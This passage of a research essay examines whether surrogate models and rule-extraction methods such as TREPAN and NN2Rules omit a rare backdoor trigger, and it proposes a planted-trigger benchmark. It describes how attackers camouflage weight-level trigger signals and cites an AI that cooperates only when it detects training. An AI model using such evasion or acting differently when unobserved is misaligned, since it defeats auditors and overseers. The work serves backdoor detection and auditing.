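Looking for rarely used parts can also fail in much simpler cases. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula that differs from the original on exactly one input, yet every gate in it receives every possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time. A defender looking for unusual activity at individual gates would find none. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form would expose the rare condition, so they suggest that a defence could start there.

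### What further access would add

Access to a model's weights may reveal some triggers without any queries. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic calculated from a fine-tuned model's weights. It ranked the exact trigger token first in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, across two model families. It still identified the trigger when an attacker froze the layers used to calculate it, so that training left them unchanged, and camouflaged the freeze. An attacker who froze further layers and filled in the frozen block could defeat the statistic on every such model, but doing so destroyed the backdoor about half the time.

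If the auditor also has examples of the trigger, she can often recover the rule behind it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a rule only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The attack works only if training can learn the rule from those examples, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with access to the weights and equally many labelled examples can therefore repeat the training and use the resulting model to recognise triggers.

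In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found that defenders with correctly labelled examples needed about as many examples as the attackers had. But Kaneko assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger. Obtaining them, which Kaneko treats as a separate problem, is also the auditor's main difficulty.

Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when those signs are missing. Their learning-based defence may not carry over to such a system, because nobody draws its trigger at random. But whoever trained the system has the training data and a record of how the system developed, which might reveal the trigger even if the finished model is hard to interpret.

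Finally, the lender could give the auditor records of real applications. If fraudsters use the trigger in 1% of those applications, 230 records have a 90% chance of including it at least once. She would need 23,000 of her own queries for the same chance. She would compare each recorded decision with the one the main rule gives and resubmit the applications on which they disagree.

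## What extracted rules and programs leave out in tests

Even if the auditor's queries reach the trigger, the description she extracts may still omit it, and she is unlikely to detect the omission by measuring average fidelity, the usual test. If she checks the main rule, which has a fidelity of 99.99%, on 1,000 fresh queries, she has a 90% chance of measuring exactly 100%. Most extracted descriptions are less accurate, which makes the omission even harder to detect. At a fidelity of 95%, a test of 1,000 queries has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, roughly 70 times the 0.01 points that including the branch would add.

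### How TREPAN grows a tree

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a black box. TREPAN, an early method for extracting surrogates, dates from the mid-1990s, and later work still uses it as a point of comparison. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes how TREPAN turns a neural network into a decision tree using only the network's answers and its training data.

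TREPAN labels the training examples with the network's own answers and starts with a tree that has a single leaf. It then repeatedly expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. Before choosing a test for the node, it looks at no fewer than 1,000 cases. If too few training examples reach the node, it makes up queries that satisfy the conditions on the path and draws the other attributes at random, each according to its frequency in the training data. A test can take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold".

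In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN made a node a leaf once it estimated with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching that node got the same answer. Each tree could have at most 15 tests.

The loan model's reversal would fit easily within that limit. Three tests describe the model exactly: one for a steady income and no unpaid debts, then one on each side for all three trigger attributes. But TREPAN would stop after the first test, because about 99.99% of the inputs on each side then get the same answer, and 59 identical answers are enough for the required confidence. An exception has to affect about 5% of the inputs at a node for TREPAN to keep splitting it, and the loan trigger is 500 times rarer. With a threshold strict enough to detect the trigger, TREPAN would need about 30,000 identical answers before it could turn a node into a leaf.

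On four real data sets, TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of cases. They were more accurate than the trees C4.5 learned directly from the data, and usually much smaller. On 20,000 examples of DNA, TREPAN needed 10 tests and C4.5 needed 155. These are good results for a summary of a network's general behaviour, but even the most faithful trees disagreed with their networks on 4.1% of cases, about 400 times the share that the loan trigger affects.

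Some later methods exclude rare rules explicitly. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) trains a collection of decision trees on a model's answers and extracts rules that meet a minimum coverage and fidelity. It then repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most uncovered cases, and stops when the best remaining rule would add less than 0.5% of the cases. This keeps the set small enough for people to explore on a screen, but the cutoff is 50 times the frequency of the loan trigger.

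An omission can also affect anything built on the surrogate. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) describe a tool that answers questions about decision trees, such as what would have to change for an applicant to get a different decision. They point out that if the tree is a surrogate, they have to assume that its fidelity is high. High average fidelity isn't enough for such questions. If a refused applicant asked how to get approved, a tree containing only the main rule would lead to the advice to find a steady income and pay off any debts, but not to the advice to rent, give a second phone number and apply at a weekend, which would also work.

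### Fidelity within subgroups

Average fidelity can hide poor results for groups much larger than the one the trigger affects. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks and logistic regressions on data about incomes, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They then compared each surrogate's average fidelity with its fidelity for the group, defined by sex or race, for which it was lowest.

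For surrogates of the whole model, the gap ranged from 0 to 13.5 percentage points. The largest gap was for a neural network trained on the bar exam data, which has five racial groups. The worst-served group was not always the smallest.

The gaps grew as explanations of individual decisions used fewer attributes. The pattern was less regular for surrogates of the whole model, though restricting decision trees to fewer attributes could also widen the gap.

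Balagopalan and colleagues also copied examples from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size, then trained new trees. This did not reliably reduce the gaps, and in one case it widened them substantially. Weighted scores may have the same problem, since weighting examples amounts to copying them.

The applications that meet the loan trigger are an extreme subgroup, because a description without the branch gets every one of them wrong. But Balagopalan and colleagues knew which groups to compare. If the auditor measured fidelity among renters, she would find 99.8%, because the trigger occurs in only about one in 470 of their applications. Among renters who also give a second phone number, she would find about 95%, but she has no reason to pick that pair of attributes out of 4,950 possible pairs until she has seen a reversal.

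Fidelity also depends on which inputs the test uses. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear formulas to the predictions of neural networks. On Californian house prices, with training restricted to the middle 80% of incomes, the formula accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions within that range, but only 29% in the poorest tenth. Fidelity measured on the auditor's queries may therefore not hold for the applications the lender receives. On medical insurance costs, a formula that accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions was worse at predicting the actual costs than a linear formula fitted directly to them. These experiments don't measure how often surrogates lose a branch, because a linear formula can't contain one.

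### Rules read from the network itself

Someone with access to a network's weights can sometimes extract every rule. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) does this for small networks whose inputs are categories. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Within any region of inputs where no unit switches between the two, the network is a linear formula. NN2Rules works forward through the layers, finds the conditions that define each region, and writes them as rules. The full list gives the same answer as the network on every possible input, so it must include any trigger the network has learned.

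The full list of extracted rules can be very long. A network for predicting incomes, with nine hidden units, produced 12,802 rules, of which only 553 applied to any training example. Lal and Mithal tested these 553 separately, comparing them with a simplified version of TREPAN that used only the training data and generated no queries. They measured fidelity both on all test cases and on the cases the network got wrong.

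| Data set | Rules: full list, short list | Short list: all cases, network's errors | Simplified TREPAN: all cases, network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802, 553 | 99.2%, 98.2% | 94.9%, 85.5% |
| Contraception | 2,064, 134 | 95.9%, 93.3% | 93.6%, 90.4% |
| Nursery admissions | 280, 242 | 98.5%, 53.1% | 98.4%, 87.5% |
| Cars | 182, 163 | 94.5%, 53.8% | 95.1%, 38.5% |

On the cars data, TREPAN's tree agreed with the network on 95.1% of all cases but on only 38.5% of the cases the network got wrong. The percentages suggest that the network made 13 errors, of which TREPAN's tree reproduced five and the short list seven, so this row is weak evidence about which method is better. It is also weak evidence about the original TREPAN, which can generate its own queries where training examples are scarce.

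The nursery data show more clearly what pruning removes, because both lists come from the same network. Deleting 38 rules that applied to no training example left overall fidelity at 98.5%, but the short list reproduced only about 17 of the network's 32 errors. Because there are only two possible answers, the list gave the correct answer in the other cases, making the network look right about 15 times when it was wrong. Lal and Mithal conclude that users can safely prune the list to make it easier to understand. Their income results support this, but their nursery results do not support it for users who want to find the network's mistakes.

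The full list can also be impractical. NN2Rules considers the attributes in a fixed order, and a rule that uses one attribute must also specify all the earlier ones. If the loan trigger involved the last of the 100 attributes, every rule that used it would also have to specify the other 99. The list would include the reversal, but it would be split among an unmanageable number of rules.

### Programs that reproduce wrong answers

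In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) extract programs from the mistakes that people and language models make on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

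For each wrong answer, LeGris and colleagues give a language model the puzzle, that answer and a reference program that implements the correct rule. The language model proposes replacements for up to two, four or eight lines of the program, with five attempts at each limit. Software then deletes any lines that no longer affect the output, runs the program and keeps it if it reproduces the wrong answer.

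This procedure captured 49.1% of 7,402 wrong human answers. It captured between 51.5% and 62.8% of the wrong answers from two language models, one of which was tested at three levels of reasoning effort. On the half of the puzzles with human-written reference programs, it captured 52.5% of the human errors, while an exhaustive search of more than 16 million one-line changes captured 25.8%.

For grids of ten or more cells, LeGris and colleagues discard a wrong answer if it differs from the correct one in at most two cells, because many such answers looked like misplaced mouse clicks. They also accept a program whose output is up to two cells away from the wrong answer, provided no other proposed program comes closer. This is a reasonable way to remove human slips, but they apply the same filter to language models, which don't use a mouse. A model might miscopy a cell, or it might follow a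 rule with a real exception, at the corners of the grid, for example. They ran each model ten times on every puzzle, so a near miss that recurred across runs would be worth checking as a possible exception.

On the half of the puzzles with human-written reference programs, programs for wrong human answers were 19.1% shorter than the references. The procedure itself tends to shorten programs, so LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers, and those programs were 5.2% shorter. The difference of 13.9 percentage points is their estimate of how much simpler the solvers' rules were. On the other half, where a language model wrote the reference programs, the difference was 21.5 points.

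The strongest evidence about the solvers comes from varying only their reasoning effort. On a shared set of puzzles, the programs for GPT-OSS-120B's errors were 18.6% shorter than the controls at high effort and 29.3% shorter at low effort. A general tendency to shorten programs can't easily explain that difference.

Some solvers also seem to have settled on a rule before accounting for every example. About 21% of the captured human errors match programs that reproduce some of the puzzle's examples but not all. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red. A frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but fails on the third. These solvers were in a similar position to an auditor whose main rule fits nearly everything she has seen. But 77% of the captured errors match programs that fit none of the examples,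 so overlooking an exception explains only a minority of them.

The describing method may also explain other features of the results. The edits replace lines and never add them, so a program can't become longer than the reference. If a solver added an unnecessary exception to the correct rule, the procedure would probably fail to capture the answer, and LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are likely to be underrepresented. The control corrects for average shortening but can't restore these missing cases. The control task is also easier, because the unedited reference program already produces the correct answer. To reproduce a wrong answer, the language model has to change the program, and any change may leave other lines without a purpose.

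Each program also only has to match one output grid. In one puzzle, the reference program tries eight rotations and reflections and picks the one that fits the surrounding cells. A program that always uses the same reflection reproduces a common wrong answer without needing 14 of the reference program's lines. A person who tried all eight and wrongly picked that reflection would have drawn the same grid.

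A closer control would start with wrong answers generated by programs of known length. LeGris and colleagues made 148 such answers to check how well they could classify errors. With up to three edits, their procedure found a matching program for 147 of them, but it recovered the original program only about two-thirds of the time. Comparing the lengths of the recovered and original programs would directly measure the procedure's own simplicity bias.

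### A test with a planted trigger

None of these studies put a known rare condition into a model and then looked for it in the extracted description. A search of recent preprints found none that did, although several include parts of this design. *FIND* (2023) is a benchmark of functions whose structure is known in advance, and the best agent tested on it failed to describe 48% of them adequately. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) compares recovered triggers with planted ones in agents trained by trial and error, but it finds the triggers by searching action sequences, not by extracting rules. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses strict scoring and decoy phrases that share some of the trigger's wording without changing the model's normal behaviour, but it doesn't extract a description.

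The loan model could be the basis for the missing test. Researchers would train networks on a main rule and a reversal that depends on three randomly chosen attributes, and write matching programs in ordinary code for comparison. They would vary how often the trigger occurs by changing how common its three attributes are, and vary the number of queries separately. The table shows the expected number of hits.

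| Trigger frequency | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The three combinations with ten expected hits would separate two kinds of simplicity bias. At an assumed error rate of 0.01, four hits are needed for the two-part score to favour adding the branch, so an ideal learner should add it about 99% of the time in all three combinations, but only about 2% of the time with one expected hit. A method with a coverage cutoff of 0.5% could find the trigger that occurs once in 100 queries but would miss the two rarer ones however many queries it had. If a method needed 40 hits to add the branch instead of four, the extra loss would come from its search or its size limit.

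Every method should first work from the same recorded answers, so that differences in recovery come from the description language and the scoring rule. The languages could include ordinary decision trees, trees with TREPAN's m-of-n tests, default rules, and code written by a language model. Within each language, researchers would compare scoring by errors alone, by literals plus errors, by the two-part score, and by a version that gives extra weight to departures from the main rule. In a second round, each method would choose its own queries within the same budget. Recording how many queries hit the trigger would show whether a method never reached it or reached it and left it out of the description.

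To measure recovery, researchers would create 1,000 new applications with all three trigger attributes and 1,000 with exactly two. A description would pass if it reversed the main rule's answer for at least 99% of the first group and at most 1% of the second. A description that only stored a reversed application, or that also required an irrelevant fourth attribute, would fail on the first group, and one that named only two of the three attributes would fail on the second. The researchers would first need to run the network on both groups, because it may have learned a slightly different condition from the one they planted.

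The test would also need networks trained without a reversal, to count how often each method reports a branch that doesn't exist. Otherwise, a method that adds a branch for every unusual answer would score well on recovery. With 100 separately trained models for each combination, the margin of error on a recovery rate would be at most about 10 percentage points. Running the same test on the CodeARC functions, with one extra conditional inserted into each, could show whether language models that write programs are better at keeping a rare branch.
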